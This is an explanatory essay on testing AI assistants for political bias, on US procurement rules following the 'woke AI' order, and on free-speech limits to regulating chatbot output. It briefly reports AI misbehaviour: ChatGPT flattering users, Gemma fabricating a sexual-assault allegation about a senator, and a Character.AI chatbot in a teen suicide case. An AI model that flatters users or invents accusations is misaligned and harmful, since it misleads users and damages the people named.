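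When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others, GPT-5 agreed with it about even-handedness on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The AI graders were therefore more consistent than people, but not necessarily more accurate, since AI judges tend to share one another's errors. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. A test of political slant needs to catch that kind of evasion.

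Both companies wrote their own prompts, set their own criteria, used their own models as graders and concentrated on American politics. Anthropic did more to let outsiders check its work. As its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains, it published the prompts and the grader's instructions. A regulator could rerun the test with human graders from several political parties, but an official test would need new prompts each time because developers can train on published ones.

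### What people of both parties perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had about 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), describing the study for Stanford's business school, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger than Democrats did.

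This is better evidence of slant than a company's test of itself, because academics wrote the questions and Democrats had no obvious reason to find a bias in their own favour. Most of the questions were about values, so respondents were probably not mistaking uncomfortable facts for bias. But the study measured perceptions, and people used to slanted news may see slant in a fair answer. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. The extra trust does not show the new answers were better, since people also trust assistants that flatter them.

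OpenAI's results conflict with this study less than they appear to. OpenAI compared ChatGPT with a standard it had written itself and found little bias, but the bias it did find under pressure was greater when the pressure came from the left.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and recent figures are harder to interpret. In a 2026 LessWrong forum discussion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one participant noted that GPT-5.6 ranked furthest left of the models on both economic and social issues, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. But OpenAI had found GPT-4o more biased than the first GPT-5 models. The ranking came from making models agree or disagree with short statements. According to another comment, this method can show a model's underlying tendencies but not how well it compensates for them in a real conversation. The participants also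 wondered whether a model that scored exactly in the middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

### An assistant that passes one test and fails another

An auditor's verdict can depend entirely on what she counts. Suppose she sends three assistants 1,000 requests from the left and 1,000 from the right. Of these, 100 from the left and 200 from the right contain a false factual claim. Each assistant refuses 30 requests from each side, none containing a false claim. The figures are invented, and the argument would be the same with the sides reversed.

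| Invented figures | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused by each assistant | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| False claims corrected by assistant A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| False claims corrected by assistant B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| False claims corrected by assistant C | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

All three assistants pass a test that requires them to refuse users on the left and right equally often. Assistant A fails a test that requires equal numbers of corrections, because it corrects users on the right twice as often as users on the left. But it applies the same standard to both sides, and the numbers differ only because requests from users on the right contained more false claims.

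A regulator that demanded equal totals could create false balance. The developer could comply by turning A into B, which leaves 110 of the right's false claims uncorrected, compared with 20 for A. Users on the right would then be worse informed. The developer could also comply by having A "correct" 90 true statements from the left, which would be no better.

Assistants B and C both have a real slant, in opposite directions. B leaves 55% of the right's false claims uncorrected but only 10% of the left's, while C leaves 40% of the left's uncorrected but only 10% of the right's. The auditor can detect this by comparing the share of each side's false claims that the assistant corrects. She should also check how often it wrongly "corrects" true ones. Both checks require somebody to decide which claims are false, so a test of even-handedness depends on a standard of accuracy.

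Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter accounts that shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as accounts that shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when Republicans rated the sites. A rule against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions without any political motive, although that does not prove that Twitter had none.

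Paired prompts have the same weakness. They work well for the minimum wage, where both sides have serious arguments. If one user asks for evidence that people are changing the climate and another asks for evidence that they are not, an assistant can offer equally strong evidence only by exaggerating one case or weakening the other. A test for assistants would need to let the subject determine how much balance is due, as Ofcom's rule on due impartiality does.

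### The executive order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to enforce even-handedness through its purchasing. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

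Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. They can therefore comply partly by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. Contracts must also require a supplier to pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time.

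The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director issued guidance on 11 December, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every supplier for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, they may also ask for system prompts, details of filters, and the results of bias tests such as prompt pairs. They should avoid demanding a model's weights. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

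*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance relatively limited because it does not stop agencies from buying any particular model. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". But he told agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they could end a contract if a supplier refused to correct a breach.

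### What agencies put in their contracts

Agencies have turned the two principles into different duties. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, contains one of the fuller clauses. By default, a model must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The supplier must test for this, with prompt pairs where feasible, and repair any systematic bias at its own expense. If it does not do so in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract.

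This clause has all the parts of an enforceable rule, but its test for a breach is very broad. An accurate assistant would meet that test by systematically disfavouring the viewpoint that vaccines cause autism. A sensible official would not object, because the clause also requires factual answers, but suppliers cannot tell from it which duty prevails when the two conflict.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, repeatedly changed its mind. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft that restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and asked suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to comply. In June the GSA dropped the reference to efforts and required suppliers to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause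 Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

Companies objected that they could not promise this. Many suppliers resell or build on models that somebody else trained, and a coalition of contractors told the GSA that such firms cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that others found the term "unbiased AI principles" too vague.

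The GSA conceded most of this. The final clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. It no longer bans embedding partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers materially more biased or less truthful. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but the GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

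But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and to suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Suppliers now have a lighter duty but less protection from an official who dislikes a model's answers. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work.

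The Pentagon was stricter. In a memo dated 20 October, its head of contracting policy told the armed services that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, and gave them template contract language to adapt to each purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials must obtain enough information from a supplier to judge whether its model complies. An AI company may therefore face different standards at the GSA, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon, all derived from the same order.

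### Whether the state is choosing the viewpoint

Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, a description that fits Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 after users complained. Supporters can also cite the finding that both Democrats and Republicans perceive a left-leaning slant. A government serves people of every party, so it has good reason not to buy an assistant that lectures half of them. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

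Critics reply that the government is choosing a viewpoint and calling it neutral. The order names only one kind of dogma, which comes from the president's opponents. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's definition of DEI covers the suppression of facts about race and sex, which nobody should want in an assistant. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of academic research and political debate.

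Suppose a federal employee asks an assistant whether American employers discriminate by race. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls than similar ones with black-sounding names. Truth-seeking requires the assistant to mention such evidence. A cautious company might still train it to avoid the subject, because unconscious bias is one possible explanation for the result. The order does not require this, but a company has more to lose from an answer that angers officials than from one that leaves something out.

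In *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), civil-rights groups drew on their work against discrimination by AI systems to urge the GSA to strengthen its rules. If a developer adjusts a model to treat racial groups more equally, these organizations may see the change as removing bias, while the administration may see it as adding bias. Both sides can use the word "unbiased" sincerely, so a contract that does not define it lets whoever enforces the contract decide what it means.

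Purchasing rules can also affect people who never deal with the government, because a company may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) describes the order as encouraging companies to censor their chatbots and compares it to China's state-driven approach. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because an American company can decline federal contracts and keep selling to the public, whereas a Chinese company needs the regulator's approval to offer a public chatbot. The comparison is fairer about incentives, since unclear limits encourage caution in both countries.

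Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies have already changed in response. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised Claude's neutrality as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, five months before the order, so the campaign cannot be its only reason.

The order's supporters also have reason to want more precise wording, because a later president could keep the GSA's clause and decide that "unsolicited ideological content" means scepticism about climate policy or praise for traditional families. The government could guard against this by publishing the kinds of test prompts it uses and the score a model must reach. It could have people from both parties grade answers to questions about values, and check factual answers against the evidence. Before suspending a model, it could give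 the supplier written reasons and a chance to reply.

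## How free-speech law limits these standards

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from restricting speech, whether they use a statute, a regulator's order or a court's award of damages. A company that wanted to overturn a public standard for its assistant's answers would probably argue as follows:

1. What an assistant writes is protected speech.
2. A standard for its answers depends on what they say.
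3. Courts must give rules of that kind their strictest review.
4. Most such standards would fail it.

This argument is strong against some standards but weak against others. If it held against all of them, American legislators could do little about flattery, falsehood or political slant except ask companies to address them voluntarily.

### Whose speech it might be

Few people claim that an assistant has rights of its own. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whom the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its analysis of SB 1119, says ChatGPT has no more rights than a toaster. But he adds that restricting an AI's output might violate the rights of people. They could be the company's staff, a user who wants help writing something, or one who wants to read the answer.

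The company's claim starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws on social media. Most Supreme Court justices treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, even when an algorithm carries them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but doubted that this reasoning would cover a platform that lets a language model make those choices, because perhaps no human has chosen what to express.

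On that view, the more carefully a company shapes a model's answers, the stronger its free-speech claim is. Eugene Volokh and colleagues think a model may be a conduit for the ideas of a small group that "meticulously" crafts its output. Anthropic could make that claim about Claude's refusal to help build weapons, which its constitution for Claude requires. OpenAI could hardly make it about ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe, which nobody at the company chose and which its Model Spec discouraged. A company that calls an answer its own expression will also find it harder to disown that answer in a libel case.

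A user who asks for a speech against a new tax has a stronger claim, because the assistant is helping her express herself, as a hired speechwriter would. A user who only wants to read an answer can rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law had required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law to protect the addressees' rights, without deciding whether the foreign publishers had any. This is the best argument for protecting assistants' answers, because it applies even if nobody with rights wrote them. It is much less useful to a company defending an answer that deceived the reader.

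### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output ended before an appeals court ruled on the question. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued that October. The defendants, who included Google, argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

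On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she asked why the output was speech. The defendants had compared it with the lines of video-game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained what made the two alike. Conway cited Justice Barrett's doubts and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

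The judge declined to decide so early in the case whether free-speech law protects chatbots, although some headlines reported that she had found them unprotected. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, guessed that the defence lawyers would read her words "at this stage" as an invitation to change her mind later.

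TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Judge Conway that a model's output is not speech because the model generates it by statistical methods, without human intent. It pointed out that copyright law already refuses to protect such text. The comparison is weak because copyright exists to reward authors, so it matters whether a text has one, while the free-speech case for assistants rests largely on their readers' rights. The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had overlooked several groups of people with rights at stake. It wanted a prompt appeal because early rulings on a new medium can set the default for decades.

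In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

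Future judges may well treat an assistant's ordinary text as speech, since people read it. Another part of Conway's order may therefore last longer. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

A 2026 ruling on AI images also left the question open. Minnesota banned AI tools that add realistic intimate body parts to a picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reasons were that xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance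 of interests favoured the state. xAI has appealed.

### When a rule depends on what the assistant says

Under the usual test, a rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Judge Smith (2026) restated that test in March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged California's design code for online services that children use. As a rough guide, a rule is content-based if an official has to read the assistant's answer to know whether the company broke the rule. Standards for accuracy, flattery and even-handedness all fit that description.

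A rule against flattery may be especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. SB 1119 restricts excessive praise of children but not excessive criticism, so a company could argue that it targets one viewpoint, the kind of speech restriction courts distrust most. The state could answer that it is regulating a manipulative technique, whatever the subject of the conversation.

Rules about design are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. A rule that switches off long-term memory or overnight notifications applies no matter what the assistant says, so courts usually ask only whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a California law on addictive social-media feeds for minors. Smith's opinion added that covering services many children use does not by itself make a law depend on content,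 since those services might include ride-hailing or payment apps. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, finds both rulings encouraging, though she filed a brief on California's side.

SB 1119 could be challenged as content-based because it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Several trial judges elsewhere have found laws content-based because they singled out websites for social interaction. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, rejected a similar argument about social media in 2025, so the state has an advantage in courts there.

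The time limits in California's SB 1119 are legally riskier than its other default settings. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, and on 27 February 2026 a federal judge blocked it while NetChoice's challenge continues (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California could argue that SB 1119 differs because it limits children's access to a machine rather than to other people. That argument would work only if judges gave a machine's output less protection than human speech.

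Legislators could also regulate the causes of flattery, for example by barring companies from training models on children's thumbs-up ratings. Enforcing such a law would not require judging any of a model's answers. A company might still argue that choosing how to train a model is a way of choosing what it will say.

### Where courts relax the strictest review

Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of review, the government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Some rules about content are not subject to this test.

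In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because minors have no right to such material and the checks burden adults only incidentally. A state could probably require age checks for an assistant that writes erotica. Extending the reasoning to flattery or bad advice would be much harder. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to create a new category of speech that states could restrict only for children.

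Lower courts are divided over laws that limit minors' access to more ordinary speech. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis link that result to *Paxton* in *netchoice*, a page of critical posts on the website Techdirt. The same month, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental-consent rules but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

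States have long punished doctors and lawyers for bad advice, but *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a state to regulate an assistant's counselling as treatment instead of speech. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, known as conversion therapy. An appeals court had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct. The Supreme Court ruled for Chiles, holding that the ban, when applied to talk therapy, restricted speech by viewpoint and needed stricter review. A law requiring assistants to give a worried teenager certain opinions would meet the same objection. SB 1119's ban on trying to diagnose or treat a child is legally safer because it applies whatever the advice is.

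Speech does not lose protection just because it is false, either. Xavier Alvarez falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law that prosecutors had used against him. Congress then passed a narrower law against telling such lies to obtain money or other benefits. The proposal by Evans and colleagues to penalise negligent falsehoods without proof of harm looks more like the law the Court struck down. Courts can still hold a company liable for libel, or for lying to customers about its safety tests.

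### Whether the remaining rules would fail

A rule that gets the strictest review usually fails, and even bans on terrible speech can fail in part. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in the case of a former nurse who posed online as a depressed young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. A ban on AI assistants encouraging children to harm themselves would have a better chance, because courts give great weight to protecting children.

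The California Assembly committee's staff defended SB 1119 by arguing that it mostly covered abhorrent statements for which a human adult would probably be liable. That is plausible for statements encouraging self-harm but not for flattery, since an adult would not be liable for overpraising someone's short story.

A general duty of even-handedness would probably fail. In *Moody*, the majority held that a state may not override private companies' choices about speech to produce a better political balance. The federal order on "woke AI" avoids much of this difficulty by applying to what the government buys.

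A company can also challenge a rule as too vague to follow. Smith's panel kept two parts of California's design code on hold for this reason, one on the use of children's data and one on manipulative designs. Both depended on whether a business had reason to know that something was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The state offered extreme examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. Smith asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, and noted that a company with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction.

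The phrase "disproportionate to the context," used to describe praise, raises some of the same problems. SB 1119 is better protected from legal challenge because a company only has to take reasonable measures against such praise, and its risk assessment covers severe harm to a reasonable child rather than any harm to any child.

A law may last for years even if its constitutionality is doubtful. To strike down a whole law before anyone has applied it, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. Smith's panel lifted the block on the design code as a whole because NetChoice had not gathered that evidence. In Florida, a judge called the state's social-media law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026).

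### Warnings, risk reports and compulsory audits

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make companies speak, so it affects any oversight that relies on notices and reports. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let the state require disclosure of those costs because the information was factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to preventing deception. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary expected SB 1119's notices to pass this test. They are probably right about a notice that the user is talking to an AI, because nobody disputes that fact.

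Health warnings are more contested. In 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social-media services show warnings to minors, and the state appealed. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a brief in which 18 attorneys general defend the warnings as "fact-based notices". In a complaint against a similar Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026) argues that the law makes companies deliver the state's preferred message. By November, warning laws in California (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*) and New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*) also faced lawsuits. A label stating that assistants can worsen delusions would face the same kind of challenge, and the state would need good evidence to win.

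Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 are the most serious threat to compulsory risk reports. California's design code required companies to report on the risks their services posed to children and to plan how to reduce them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that this made companies give opinions on which content might harm children and pressed them to censor it on the state's behalf. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against the parts of a social-media law that required large companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each.

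California gave up those parts of the social-media law in a February 2025 settlement. The design code's reporting duty was still blocked in March 2026.

SB 1119's risk assessments look similar to the reports that the court objected to in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Those reports covered the risk that children would see speech the state disliked, and SB 1119 requires a company to predict which of its chatbot's replies could cause a child severe emotional harm. But the court suggested that reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable, and California can argue that it is asking a manufacturer about its own product rather than asking a website to judge other people's posts. How much that argument helps will depend on whether judges see the chatbot's output as the company's expression, a question *Garcia* left open.

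Requiring a company to undergo an audit raises fewer free-speech problems than requiring it to publish a report. An auditor who reads logs and interviews staff is collecting evidence, as a tax inspector does, and the opinion she signs is her own rather than the company's. The legal risk is greater when a company must publish conclusions it disputes. Legislators could require the company to disclose only facts, such as how many test conversations it ran and how many failed a stated test, and let the auditor publish her judgment under her own name.

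A requirement to report numbers can still fail under the First Amendment. The provisions blocked in *X Corp.* included requirements to report counts of posts. An audit of political bias would be vulnerable to challenge because the choice of what to count reflects a political opinion. Illinois's audits of catastrophic risk are safer because preventing cyberattacks and nerve-agent attacks has little to do with opinions.

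### Europe's test of proportionality

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to express them, so a European court can consider users' interests without first deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A government may limit this freedom if the limit has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar test. Courts applying these tests do not presume that a rule about content is invalid.

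A country that banned assistants from encouraging users' delusions would have a legitimate aim, and its government could argue that warnings had not worked. If it pursued that aim by banning all praise, the ban would probably fail a free-speech challenge, because a narrower rule could prevent most of the harm.

The European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to require political balance, at least from broadcasters. In 2022 it upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of NIT, a television channel that had repeatedly broken rules on balanced news. The court has been less willing to let states punish falsehood. In 2005 it ruled for Sergey Salov, a Ukrainian lawyer prosecuted for passing on a forged newspaper that falsely reported a presidential candidate's death. A European rule requiring assistants to be truthful would therefore also need careful limits.

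The Digital Services Act leaves companies to do much of the balancing between reducing risks and protecting speech. The systemic risks they must assess include risks to freedom of expression, and their measures against those risks must be proportionate. The duty to assess risks resembles the one that the Ninth Circuit blocked in California, so OpenAI may have to write an assessment for EU regulators that California could not demand. Because companies have this discretion, one that fears a fine for doing too little may make its assistant avoid lawful subjects.

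### Official pressure without a law

Officials can also get a company to change its assistant's answers without a law that requires it. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. No legislature could have ordered a chatbot to rank Trump higher, but a company might find it cheaper to change the answer than to fight an investigation.

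The Supreme Court has forbidden threats of this kind since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers followed up with visits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not use threats against them to suppress it. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company understood the official's words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. By these measures, Bailey's letters were unlawful threats or close to it.

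The joint letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025 deserves the same scrutiny, because they can sue the companies too. It is easier to defend, because it concerned suicides and delusions and they did not ask for a particular political answer. Some official complaints are plainly justified. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a Google model for developers, had invented a sexual-assault allegation against her, and Google withdrew the model from one of its services within days.

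People who lose access to information this way seldom have a remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit by social-media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because they could not show that the pressure had caused the removals. Chatbot users would find this even harder to show, because they do not know how the chatbot would have answered without the pressure.

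Publishing officials' requests would help. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards from civil-society groups, platforms should report governments' demands to remove content. The Digital Services Act requires companies to count the formal orders they receive from European authorities. A model bill that American free-speech campaigners published in 2023 would make federal officials disclose their contacts with social-media companies about users' posts.

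A register for assistants would need to include informal requests from officials and record who asked, what they wanted, and whether the company changed its model, system prompt or filters. It could delay entries that might harm a criminal investigation. Both officials and companies should have to report these requests, because a company that has given in to a threat may be afraid to reveal it.

### Which rules are most likely to survive in the United States

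This ranking orders the kinds of rule from least to most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It is a judgment based on the cases so far, few of which involved AI assistants.

| Rank | Kind of rule | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bans on deceiving customers | A company may not claim tests it did not run | False commercial claims have no protection |
| 2 | Age checks for sexual material | An assistant that writes erotica must keep children out | *Paxton* upheld a similar law |
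| 3 | Design rules that ignore content | No overnight notifications to children | Courts apply a more lenient test |
| 4 | Short factual notices | "You are talking to an AI" | The fact is not in dispute |
| 5 | Audits of records and test results | An auditor checks that a company ran its safety tests | The auditor gives her own opinion, but publication can cause trouble |
| 6 | Narrow bans on serious harm to children | An assistant may not encourage self-harm | The interest is compelling, but the rule depends on content |
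| 7 | Time limits and health warnings | Two hours a day; a mental-health label | Judges have blocked similar laws for social media |
| 8 | Reports on harmful but lawful content | A company must explain how it defines disinformation | The Ninth Circuit blocked such reports |
| 9 | Bans on flattery | No disproportionate praise | The rule depends on content and is open to attack as vague |
| 10 | General duties of truth or political balance | Every answer must be accurate and even-handed | *Alvarez* and *Moody* point strongly the other way |

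Flattery bans would rank higher if they covered only children and used a measurable test, such as whether an assistant gives a story higher marks when told that the child wrote it than when told that a stranger did. Court rulings could also change the order quickly. If the appeals court upholds Colorado's labels, health warnings will look much safer legally. A ruling that assistants' answers are not speech would make almost every rule in the lower half of the table easier to defend.
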